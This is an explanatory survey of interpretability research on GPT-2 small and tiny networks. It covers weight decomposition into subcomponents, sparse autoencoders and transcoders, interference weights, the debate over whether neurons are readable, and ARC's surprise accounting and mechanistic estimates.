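Vigouroux and Sharkey's largest model has 85 million weights in its 12 layers, the same as GPT-2 small, but was trained on different text. Python programmers usually write "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", and the model completes both lines correctly. Vigouroux and Sharkey found 248 pieces that matter for these two prompts. They could erase either completion by removing the pieces specific to it, with almost no effect on other text. When they decomposed the model without using ordinary text, removing any of the pieces they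 found had heavy side effects.

They then swapped the write directions within two pairs of pieces, one pair in an attention matrix and one in an MLP matrix. After the swaps, the model completed the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np", including in the middle of real code. This is stronger evidence than the removals, because the training did not reward pieces for still working after such a swap. However, they tried only these two pairs.

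Decomposition can still miss backup mechanisms. If either of two mechanisms is enough for a prediction, the importance term favors marking one as unneeded, and the targeted method then leaves that one in the catch-all. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy model that learned the same copying task twice, and their decomposition missed many of the duplicates. They also found signs of hidden duplicates in the CSS experiment, but not in the numpy one. In GPT-2 small, which has backup name movers, a decomposition could reproduce the right answer and still be incomplete, like a circuit that omits the backup heads.

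Decomposing a model on a narrow target also merges pieces that always act together on the chosen text. In the four-layer model, decomposition on the two import prompts gave 77 pieces, while the full decomposition used 1,708 on the same prompts. A researcher therefore cannot explain the whole model by decomposing one small task after another and listing the results, at least not without working out how the merged pieces divide.

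### All 72 matrices of GPT-2 small

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) decomposes every weight matrix in GPT-2 small's layers into rank-one components. Each of the 72 matrices has 6,144 components, for a total of 442,368. About 32 per matrix are active on each token, or roughly 2,300 in the whole model.

They got this far by relaxing the demands. An encoder turns the residual stream into a list of numbers, one for each component, nearly all of them zero. A decoder must be able to rebuild the stream from these numbers. They also act as switches: a component is on wherever its number is above zero, and the components that are on must together reproduce the output of the matrix. For an input x and output y = Wx, training therefore minimises

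‖y − Σᵢ gᵢ(vᵢ · x)uᵢ‖²

where gᵢ is now 0 or 1, along with the decoder's error. Training compares outputs at the matrix itself instead of at the end of the model, which makes the method practical for deeper networks. But nothing requires the components to add up to the weights, and nothing tests whether the inactive ones can go in any combination. Of the four demands, only the small number of active parts and the rank-one form remain.

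Cao and colleagues defend this by comparing the methods on single matrices. For one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, a language model picked out the odd example 68% of the time for their components and 37% of the time for the adversarial method's, compared with 20% by chance. Ignoring low importances raised the adversarial method's score to 53%. In models of 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, the adversarial method stayed close to chance. When they added either of the missing requirements to a related method of their own, its scores mostly fell.

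Components get high marks on these scores mainly by responding to similar-looking text, which a component can do without being a separate working part of the model. In a test on GPT-2 small that deleted components to change chosen features at the matrix's output, Cao and colleagues' method was 3.1 times as precise as deleting random components, but only 4% of the total change fell on the chosen feature. Cao and colleagues accept that the removal test has important advantages but doubt whether parts that pass it can be obtained.

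Their main case study revisits the indirect-object circuit, using the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They looked inside six of its 26 heads:

1. In duplicate-token head 3.0, query and key components for "John" make the second "John" attend to the first. An output component then signals a repeated name.
2. In previous-token head 4.11, a key component for names helps "went" attend to the first "John", and an output component marks "went" as following a name.
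3. In induction head 5.5, a query component for names meets a key component for tokens that follow a name. Removing the pair from the weights abolishes the induction pattern.
4. S-inhibition head 8.6 receives the signals from heads 3.0 and 5.5. Its query component responds to prepositions such as "to", and its key component responds to names and pronouns, more strongly if they are repeats. Removing this pair greatly reduces attention to the second "John".
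5. Name-mover head 9.6 attends to "Mary" and makes female names more likely and male names less likely. Negative head 11.10 partly works the other way.

Wang and colleagues could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, and step 4 offers a possible explanation for one of them. The last step is less satisfactory because Cao and colleagues found no component specific to "Mary", only ones for female names in general. Those components are enough to distinguish Mary from John, but they do not explain how GPT-2 small chooses between two women, or why it predicts "Mary" instead of another woman's name. The induction head also has a component for tokens after a name, but none for tokens after "John". More components per matrix might separate these cases. The analysis also covers only one prompt, ignores layer normalisation when scoring connections between layers, and leaves out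 the MLP layers, which the circuit needs.

### What the parts do not yet explain

None of these methods decomposes the embeddings, which hold almost a third of GPT-2 small's weights and more than half of the four-layer model's. It is also unclear how much the pieces reflect the model rather than the run that found them. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that two full decompositions of the four-layer model from different random starts gave matched pieces whose directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5, where 1 means identical. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because a mechanism that needs two rank-one pieces can be split into them in many equally good ways, and only their sum is meaningful. Braun and colleagues can group pieces into larger components, but their procedure compares importances only at the same token, so it can miss mechanisms that work across several tokens.

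The more serious gap concerns how the pieces work together. Braun and colleagues trace the flow of information on one prompt at a time, and the graph for a single prediction can contain 150 pieces. The strength of each link comes from a gradient, which measures the effect of a tiny change. If a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, a tiny change has almost no effect, although removing the piece that directs the attention might have a large effect. No one can calculate the model's output from such a graph either, because that would require a rule for how pieces combine at each nonlinear step that holds on all text. Early measurements suggest that pieces in the MLP layers interact more simply than they might have, but Braun and colleagues call this evidence far from definitive.

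The choice of pieces depends on a second transformer, itself unexplained, which reads the original model's activations from every layer and assigns causal importances. The decomposition can therefore show which 205 pieces matter at a token without giving a rule that a person could use to predict them.

Finally, the explanation predicts text less well than the model. With only the pieces judged important, the four-layer model predicts text about as well as one trained with roughly a tenth of the compute. Cao and colleagues don't report a loss for GPT-2 small with all 72 matrices replaced, so the equivalent figure for their 442,368 components is unknown.

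## Whether to read learned features or the model's own neurons

Braun and colleagues use pieces of weight matrices as their units. Researchers who work from activations can instead use features that a second network is trained to find, or the neurons in the model's MLP layers. For several years most of the field preferred learned features, because superposition seemed to make neurons unreadable. In the autumn of 2026, researchers at Goodfire and in Anthropic's fellowship programme argued that neurons are readable after all.

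### Learning a dictionary of features

The case for learned features starts from a tiny network that *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) could explain completely. The network represented more features than it had neurons by mixing several rarely active features in one neuron. If GPT-2 small's neurons are mixtures of this kind, no description of a single neuron will be both short and accurate. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) therefore looks for features as directions that run across many neurons.

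A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does the looking. It takes a vector of activations x, such as the residual stream at "York", and computes

f = ReLU(W·x + b)

x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + c

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The list f has one entry for each feature, usually many times more entries than x has, and dᵢ is the direction of feature i. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

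The first part penalises errors in the copy x̂. The second penalises every feature in use, so most entries of f end up at zero.

It is often possible to recover more features than there are dimensions if few of them are active at once. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Monosemanticity* that compressed sensing relies on the same principle. For example, suppose the directions of three features A, B and C lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, so that they add up to zero. An activation equal to A is also equal to 1.5A + 0.5B + 0.5C. The sparsity penalty, which is λ times the sum of the coefficients, is λ for the first description and 2.5λ for the second, so training favours the first.

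A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so its error is ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖². Because it approximates the layer's computation, whereas an SAE describes the activations at one point, it is more useful for circuit analysis. The 2021 framework could not multiply weights through the MLP layers because of the GELU nonlinearity. With transcoders, the direct effect of one feature on a later one is again a product of fixed vectors, apart from the ReLU that switches the later feature on or off.

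GPT-2 small has been a standard subject for this work since Wu, Gao and colleagues released SAEs for it in 2024. SAE features are often easier to describe than neurons, but they aren't independent of one another. *Signal in the Noise* (2026) used SAEs to map GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, another small model, and found pairs of features that interfere even though their meanings are unrelated. Interventions based on patterns that the two models share also shifted the predictions of other models. This is evidence against treating interference as random noise, since noise from one training run shouldn't carry over to another.

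### What the dictionary leaves out

SAEs also leave a good deal of the activations unexplained. Around 2024, Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model's residual stream made the model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. That estimate was for one SAE at one layer, and a circuit made of features would need SAEs at many layers. Leo Gao broadly agreed, while Neel Nanda replied that finding the right curve for converting loss into compute is hard. Wu, Gao and colleagues had measured something similar on GPT-4, where inserting an SAE with 16 million features reduced performance to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute.

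Bushnaq points out that an SAE might capture only half of a model's features, or only a tenth, and still raise the loss only slightly, because each missing feature matters on few tokens. A larger dictionary reduces the error but causes another problem, feature splitting. A small dictionary might have one feature for the names of months, a larger one might have twelve, and a still larger one might have separate features for "May" in dates and "May" in titles. No size is obviously right, so nobody can say how many features GPT-2 small has.

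The sparsity penalty can also distort the features. Suppose a model represents "female name" and "start of a sentence" as separate directions at right angles, each with strength 1. For a female name at the start of a sentence, an SAE can use both features, with a penalty of 2λ, or one combined feature that points halfway between them, which reproduces the same activation exactly with a penalty of 1.41λ. If the SAE has enough spare features, training therefore favors a combined feature for any common combination, whether or not later layers use that combination as a unit.

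In November 2026 nuppal, in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, set out to replace every attention and MLP part of GPT-2 with transcoders, then pick a behaviour and find the features that produce it. The MLP layers get the ordinary kind. Attention needs two more, one for the values and one for the queries and keys, because it moves information between tokens. For head h, the query and key transcoders compute

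q̂ = b + Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ and k̂ = b′ + Σⱼ a′ⱼu′ⱼ

where aᵢ is the strength of query feature i at the current token and a′ⱼ that of key feature j at an earlier one. The attention score is q̂·k̂/8, as in GPT-2 small itself. Apart from the constants, it is a sum with one term, aᵢa′ⱼ(uᵢ·u′ⱼ)/8, for every pair of active features. About 10 to 20 features are active at each token, with more in the later layers. With 15 on each side, a researcher has 225 terms to look at for one head and one pair of tokens, and each term has a possible meaning, such as "a repeated name looks for names".

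We can judge how much of GPT-2 such a replacement explains by its loss with all the transcoders in place at once, when each one receives inputs that the earlier ones have distorted. Attention is especially sensitive to these distortions because the softmax exponentiates the scores. An error of 1 in one token's score changes the ratio of its weight to another token's by a factor of about 2.7.

### Why correct features would not be enough

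Even if someone solved all this and found the right features for every layer, the connections between the features could still be misleading. Such a connection, called a virtual weight, is the dot product of the direction that one feature writes and the direction that a later one reads. In the earlier example of three features in a plane, suppose the model only needs to pass each feature on unchanged. Each feature then has a virtual weight of 1 to its own later copy, which is correct, and −0.5 to the later copy of each of the other two. Six of the nine weights exist only because the plane has too few dimensions.

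Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, suspect that these interference weights are the main obstacle to explaining a whole model rather than one prediction at a time. On a single prompt, most of the features that could interfere are inactive, but an explanation meant to hold on all text has to account for every weight. In their simplest toy model, which squeezes 100 features through 20 dimensions, the useful weights matched across two training runs, but the rest did not. In a harder version, useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, so one can't isolate the useful ones by keeping only the large weights.

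The best evidence from a real language model comes from Turner, Wu and Batson's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Anthropic, August 2026). They trained a one-layer transformer with four heads, 1,024 neurons, a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters on English text and code. The model has no layer normalisation, so every path through it is a fixed product of matrices. They fitted a transcoder with 4,096 features to the MLP layer, then wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and logits. There are 331 million of these weights, more than a hundred times the number of parameters. With the transcoder's error added back, they reproduce the model exactly.

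Given "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to the logits favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Turner and colleagues gave each weight two scores to separate such weights from useful ones.

Effectiveness measures how much a weight moves the predictions, as an estimate of the KL divergence that removing it would cause. For a weight w that feeds a logit directly, it is

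½w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is the activity of the weight's source and p is the probability of the token it favours. Consider a weight of 2 from a token that makes up one in every 1,000. If the favoured token usually has a probability of 10% there, the effectiveness is 0.00018. If the probability is one in a million, because other parts of the model rule that token out, the effectiveness is 0.000000002. The weight is the same size in both cases.

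Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed. For the same kind of weight, the change at each token is

ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw if the favoured token comes next

and the first term alone if it doesn't. With w = 2, s = 1 and p = 10%, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.09 when some other token follows and raises it by 1.91 when the favoured one does. The weight therefore pays for itself if the favoured token follows at least 4.5% of the time. "Utions" never follows "IN", so that weight can only do harm. Its effectiveness, though, is about a thousandth of that of the best weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness removes it from the top of the list and moves "E" up to second place, behind "T".

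Raw weights aren't always so misleading. One feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest weights on pieces of Chinese characters. But another responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, and its largest weights are on Arabic script. A third is active almost only on line breaks in computer code, yet its strongest direct weights are negative ones on other kinds of white space. Attention carries signals from the surrounding code to this feature at both line breaks and spaces, and the negative weights cancel those signals at the spaces, which someone reading only the positive weights would miss.

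Turner and colleagues then removed the least effective weights and measured the loss on new text:

| Virtual weights kept | Number | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 |

Performance was much worse when only 1% of the weights were kept, which is roughly the size of the original model. The most effective weights were nearly all helpful, but helpful and harmful ones were mixed together in the middle range. A better way to score weights wouldn't allow many more to be removed, because 47.6% of a random sample had positive average helpfulness. Many of those help very little. By a rough estimate, 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total help, but that is still about 8 million weights, almost three times the number of parameters in the original model. The estimate also ignores the effect of removing many weights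 at once.

So removing interference leaves a one-layer model with more connections to explain than it started with. Turner and colleagues attribute this to the choice of units and hope to find better ones, such as units that group tokens by language or part of speech. Some of their transcoder's features are still polysemantic, and the heads may be too. Subcomponents would have the same problem, because they also read from and write to the residual stream and would have their own virtual weights.

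### The case that neurons were readable all along

Nick Cammarata worked on several of the studies that persuaded the field to give up on neurons, but now thinks the field misread them. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) presents this as a working hypothesis based on image and language models, with stronger evidence from the image models. Almost none of the neurons in the final layer of InceptionV1, an old image model, were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements in network design, keeping the size and training data the same, and now finds 99–100% of those neurons easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts rather than combining unrelated ones. For example, a smaller version had one neuron for cars in general where a larger version had several for particular kinds. Feature splitting in dictionaries looks much the same, so using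 neurons doesn't settle how finely to divide concepts.

A well-known circuit in InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car feature over a set of dog neurons, so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now reports that nothing later in the network reads that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published example of a feature being spread out and recovered this way.

For language models, Cammarata blames weak tools. OpenAI's 2023 attempt to describe GPT-2's neurons automatically, which Cammarata started, rated about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. A preliminary audit of the much newer Qwen3-32B treated the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity separately, which Cammarata calls poles. About 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Many apparently unrelated jobs turned out to be connected. One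 neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then later in training to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this growth recursive generalization. Another neuron, for the Titanic, seemed to have odd extra jobs because the tool covered only earlier text and so didn't show that the neuron was also anticipating the word "boat".

Cammarata admits that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still need explaining. This is a problem for the argument. An ingenious person can find a story that connects almost any two uses of a neuron, so the useful test of a story is whether it helps predict anything.

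Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tried to test this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, the experts. They ran three kinds of test:

- For sparsity, they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on each pass. The loss rose by 2.9%.
- To find out how many jobs each neuron has, they traced what drives it and what uses its output, then grouped the results. Most neurons had one group, or one that mattered far more than the rest.
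- For prediction, AI agents ran experiments on a neuron and wrote a description. A judge model used it to tell passages where the neuron was active from random text, with 95% accuracy. Values simulated from descriptions undid 73% of the damage from removing a neuron, as a share of the most that could be undone, when it was strongly active. The descriptions also allowed a model to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens.

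These results are much better than what researchers achieved in 2023, but the 95% is easier to reach than it sounds. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron is active. On ordinary text, the judge would raise about 50 false alarms for every correct detection. The 73% is harder to reach because it depends on the strength of each activation, but it covers only one neuron at a time, and only that neuron's strong activations.

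*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what neurons add to the model's output instead of what activates them. A neuron always adds a multiple of one fixed vector, so its effect should be more stable than its causes. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when the question is who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic by the usual standard because unrelated inputs activate it, but judged by its output it does one thing. An earlier automatic description of it didn't mention "John".

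Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but these neurons mostly stood for concepts related to that fact.

They read the outputs with the J-lens, which averages the effect of tiny changes at a layer over many positions in text to get one fixed translation into concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that some positions contribute noise that corrupts this average. More important for full understanding, the 1% leaves half of the problem open. We can know that a neuron adds "John" without knowing when it will do so, and if a password cracker, a Gospel and a dozen other things can each trigger it, the explanation has to list them all.

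In their companion study of safety applications, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally worked better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Single neurons can evidently be useful well before anyone has explained every neuron in the model.

### What this means for GPT-1 and GPT-2

Cammarata's argument is less encouraging for GPT-1 and GPT-2 than for newer models, because if old designs made neurons messy, one would expect these two to have messy neurons. But Cammarata thinks even the original InceptionV1 was less tangled than it looked, because its least legible neurons grew into neighbouring territory when retrained. Someone could look for the same growth in the retrained copies of GPT-2 small that Gurnee and colleagues used.

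Their MLP neurons also work differently. In Qwen and Llama, a neuron computes two weighted sums of the stream, g and u, and its activation is SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU is a curve much like GELU. The first sum acts as a gate for the second. A neuron in GPT-1 or GPT-2 computes only one weighted sum and passes it through GELU. Suppose such a neuron should be active only when two properties are both present, each with a typical strength of 1. A threshold of 1.5 on their sum works in the typical case, but a single property with a strength of 2 also activates the neuron. A gated neuron with one property in g and the other in u would stay at 0, because the product is 0 when either is absent. This might make gated neurons cleaner. However, a gated neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and both directions need explaining. GELU never goes below about −0.17, so only the positive direction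 matters much in GPT-2's neurons.

Model size also matters. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 models and measured the share of its neurons each model must keep at every token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Three other families of dense models showed the same two trends.

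These figures imply that the smallest Gemma 3 has about 37,000 neurons, almost exactly as many as GPT-2 small. If GPT-2 small behaves similarly, an explanation would have to follow about 14,000 of its neurons at every token. This is only an extrapolation, since Gemma is newer and gated, but it suggests that sparsity is a weaker argument for neurons in a small model than in a large one. Even for the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, inneratom-ai counts about 18% of active neurons under their rule. Their own figure was 7.8% because they left untouched a shared expert that handles every token. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the 18% to 12%.

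A 2.9% rise in loss is not small either for anyone who wants a full explanation. In the four-layer model that Braun and colleagues decomposed, it would be a rise of about 0.08, which by their measurements would be equivalent to losing between 18% and 73% of the training compute. The weak activations that the test discards may carry much of what the model learned late in training.

Evidence from GPT-2 mostly favours the older view, though it comes from older tools. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4's short descriptions captured over half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of the roughly 307,000 neurons in the largest GPT-2, or 1.7%. In GPT-2 small, the universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues identified are readable but few, and the rest could be unreadable or just different in each training run. Single neurons are clearly the wrong unit for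 explaining how the model compares years, because only the combined output of about ten neurons favours the later years.

But polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. The same post lists three other possible causes: features that are at right angles to one another but not lined up with the neurons, features that the model represents nonlinearly, and computation that doesn't use features. As an example of the first, if one feature activates two neurons as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, even though two dimensions are enough for two features. A rotation would separate these features without an enormous dictionary. Cammarata could therefore be right that superposition was the wrong explanation, even if the neurons of GPT-2 small were poor units of analysis.

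testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises an objection that applies to both views. Descriptions that work on ordinary documents may fail on gibberish, on strange tokens that upset a model, or on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. A description should also predict more than one could guess from reading the prompt. For GPT-2 small these are cheap tests to run, and full understanding would have to pass them.

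Clean neurons would not remove interference either. The weight from "IN" to "utions" connects two tokens and involves no learned feature. In GPT-2 small, 36,864 neurons write into 768 dimensions, so most of their outputs must overlap. If 14,000 equally active neurons wrote in random directions, their combined effect along any one direction would typically be about 4.3 times the size of a single neuron's output. Trained directions aren't random, and training must have arranged them so that the overlaps do limited harm. But anyone who reads a connection between two neurons from the weights still faces the doubt that Turner and colleagues had about "utions".

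### An experiment on GPT-2 small

The clear advantage of neurons is that they leave no reconstruction error, since running GPT-2 small on its own neurons reproduces GPT-2 small. Transcoders introduce some error before anyone describes their units, but they usually have far fewer active units at each token. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) dispute that benefit in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that MLP neurons were as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. Their result covers circuits for particular tasks, whereas the 14,000 figure is an estimate of what it takes to preserve predictions on all text.

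A fair comparison would therefore score descriptions and reconstruction together. Researchers would describe every neuron in GPT-2 small and every feature in a full set of transcoders, using the same total number of words for each set. A simulator would predict all the activations from the descriptions, and the researchers would run the model on those predictions in every MLP layer at once, leaving attention as it is. They would then compare the compute recovered on ordinary text and the KL divergence on the unusual kinds of text that testingthewaters lists. If the neurons scored better, there would be little reason to train a dictionary for this model. If both did badly, the problem might be describing units in words, and the next step would be to try units like subcomponents.

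A second experiment could test Cammarata's explanation of why the neurons are hard to read. It would train two models of GPT-2 small's size on the same text, one with the 2019 design and one with gated neurons and other recent changes, and have raters describe neurons from both without knowing which model they came from. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that SAEs and other methods can produce plausible explanations even of random networks, so the raters should also describe neurons from an untrained copy. If the descriptions predicted the neurons' activity well only in the newer design, the old architecture would be the cause, and GPT-1 and GPT-2 would remain hard to read neuron by neuron. If they predicted it well in both designs, the poor scores of 2023 would mostly be due to the tools, and the neurons of GPT-1 and GPT-2 would be worth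 studying again.

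## The view that understanding must predict performance from the weights

Researchers score a circuit, a dictionary of features or a set of subcomponents by measuring performance on samples of text. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, instead holds that explaining a trained model means deducing how well it performs from its structure, without measuring it on samples.

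ARC has tried this on very small networks. Its *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters, but it has failed to understand one with 432 as well. GPT-2 small has almost 300,000 times as many parameters as that second model.

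### An estimate that competes with sampling

ARC calls such a deduction a mechanistic estimate. If a model has to choose among ten positions, anyone can crudely estimate its accuracy at 10% without looking at the weights. ARC therefore measures an estimate's squared error for a given amount of computation and compares it with the error of random sampling.

Sampling is a hard baseline to beat. If a model's true accuracy is p, running it on N random inputs gives an estimate with an average squared error of p(1 − p)/N. For an accuracy of 95.3%, 10,000 runs typically give an estimate within about 0.2 percentage points of the true value. A mechanistic estimate has to get at least as close using no more computation than those runs.

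ARC conjectures that this is always possible, and set out the idea as the matching sampling principle in *Competing with sampling* (2025). Every model should have an explanation, at most about as long as its list of weights, from which an algorithm can produce an estimate in the time of 1/ε² runs with

average squared error ≤ ε² × variance of the model's output

which is what 1/ε² random samples would achieve. As it stands, an explanation could pass by simply containing the answer. ARC's full version therefore has the algorithm answer a randomly chosen question from a large family of questions about the model.

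The estimate must also be mechanistic, a word that ARC has not formally defined. Suppose a rough analysis of a network with n yes-or-no inputs suggests that its average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred test inputs. Someone who trusts samples would conclude that it nearly always outputs 1. A mechanistic estimator would put the average at 100/2ⁿ, because it does not assume that the other inputs resemble the hundred tested and keeps the estimate of 0 for them. It can estimate 1 only by explaining the structure that produces that output.

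ARC is interested in this because of rare disasters. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, estimating its probability directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knows the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately, using about 3 million samples in total, and multiply the results.

### Counting surprise

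ARC's test for full understanding is surprise accounting, which it introduced in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). It adds up two quantities, both in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first counts the checks in the explanation that could have come out differently. The second measures how unlikely the model's behaviour still looks to someone who has the explanation.

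ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. Without an explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin toss that came up heads, so the total is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR adds 1 bit for the explanation. Since an OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits, for a total of about 107. The bottom half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the top half. Checking this adds another 22 bits, one for each matching pair of gates or connections, but it removes the remaining surprise, because either a statement or its negation is always true. The total falls to 23 bits.

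Under this test, an understanding is full when the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that selected the model. If it would take about 2⁴⁰ random settings of the weights to find one that works as well as the trained model, then training supplied about 40 bits. An explanation with a total surprise of 300 bits would leave unexplained much that can't be coincidence.

### A network with ten weights

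The smallest network that ARC works through in AlgZoo reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and has to give the position of the smaller one. It is a recurrent network, which means that it reads its input one number at a time and applies the same weights at each step. Its memory consists of two neurons, u and v. ARC first rescales the neurons so that their input weights are +1 and −1, which does not affect the output. The two steps are then

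u₁ = ReLU(x₀) and v₁ = ReLU(−x₀)

u₂ = ReLU(x₁ − a·u₁ + b·v₁) and v₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + c·u₁ − d·v₁)

In the trained network, a and d lie between 0 and 1, while b and c are at least 1. Four more weights turn u₂ and v₂ into a logit for each position. Only the difference between the logits matters, and it has the form

Δ = Q·v₂ − P·u₂

where P and Q are positive. The network is right if Δ is negative when x₁ is the larger number and positive when x₀ is.

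Since ReLU is linear on either side of zero, Δ is linear as long as the same neurons stay active. This divides the possible inputs into six regions:

| Region | Δ | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| x₀ > 0, x₁ above c·x₀ | P(a·x₀ − x₁) | Negative, correct |
| x₀ > 0, x₁ between a·x₀ and c·x₀ | (aP + cQ)x₀ − (P + Q)x₁ | Nearly always correct |
| x₀ > 0, x₁ below a·x₀ | Q(c·x₀ − x₁) | Positive, correct |
| x₀ < 0, x₁ above d·x₀ | P(b·x₀ − x₁) | Negative, correct |
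| x₀ < 0, x₁ between b·x₀ and d·x₀ | (bP + dQ)x₀ − (P + Q)x₁ | Nearly always correct |
| x₀ < 0, x₁ below b·x₀ | Q(d·x₀ − x₁) | Positive, correct |

In the first region, x₁ is larger than c·x₀ and therefore larger than both x₀ and a·x₀, so Δ is negative, as it should be. Similar reasoning works for three of the other regions. The two "between" regions contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes. The network would be perfect there if the coefficients of x₀ and x₁ were equal, and ARC found that they are equal to within about one part in 2,048.

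The error rate follows from geometry. In each of these two regions, the network changes its answer along a ray whose slope is wrong by about 1/2,048, which puts the ray about 1/4,096 of a radian away from the line x₀ = x₁. ARC draws the inputs from a normal distribution, so every direction from the origin is equally likely. The error rate is therefore the share of the full circle that lies between the rays and the line:

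2 × (1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

ARC counts the surprise as follows:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of a, b, c and d is larger than 1
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four easy regions
- about 22 bits for the near-equality of the coefficients in the other two regions, at 11 bits each

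The total is about 40 bits, since an almost exact estimate leaves nothing more to explain. One could also omit the 4 bits in the second item, because aP is smaller than P exactly when a is smaller than 1, which the first item already checks.

The comparison with training is less exact because ARC did not measure the bits of optimisation. It considers 40 a plausible match because training probably had to tune the coefficients in the two "between" regions to be almost equal. On that basis, ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

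The analysis also shows how to build a better network. If a, b, c and d are all 1 and P and Q are both 2, the "between" regions disappear, Δ is 2(x₀ − x₁) everywhere, and the network never makes a mistake.

### Where the method breaks down

The 32-parameter network has four neurons, takes three numbers and finds the second largest 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the network's weights to reduce the number of cases, and got estimates about as efficient as sampling. ARC also built an improved version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time. It is less sure that this analysis amounts to full understanding.

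Going through the regions one by one does not work for larger networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. In the ten-weight network, the first number creates two regions and the second splits each of them into three. If every later number also split each region into three, a list of ten numbers would give 2 × 3⁹, or 39,366 regions. Even at one bit per region, the surprise would be almost three times the 13,824 bits needed to store 432 weights at 32 bits each. Training cannot have supplied more bits of optimisation than the weights contain, so an explanation with this much surprise would not count as full understanding. The computation grows just as fast, so the method also does worse than sampling.

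The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of the neurons do. Two of them, neurons 2 and 4, keep track of the largest number so far. When a new number x arrives, they change approximately like this:

n₂ becomes n₂ + n₄, and n₄ becomes ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

If the list begins 0.5, 0.2, 0.9, the pair goes from (0, 0) to (0, 0.5), then (0.5, 0), then (0.5, 0.4). The two values add up to 0.5, 0.5 and then 0.9, the maximum so far at each step. Other neurons use this pair to calculate what the maximum would be with one recent number left out. If that number is the largest, the result is the second-largest.

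ARC used this idea to build a network of 22 neurons that tracks the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn. The hand-built network is right 99% of the time, but it does not explain the trained one. Most of the other 11 trained neurons have dense connections, and most of the 16 have no known counterpart in the hand-built network. The descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and the errors matter more in the more complex neurons. ARC therefore cannot deduce the 95.3% as efficiently as sampling can measure it. It has challenged others to do so, and would regard success as a major breakthrough.

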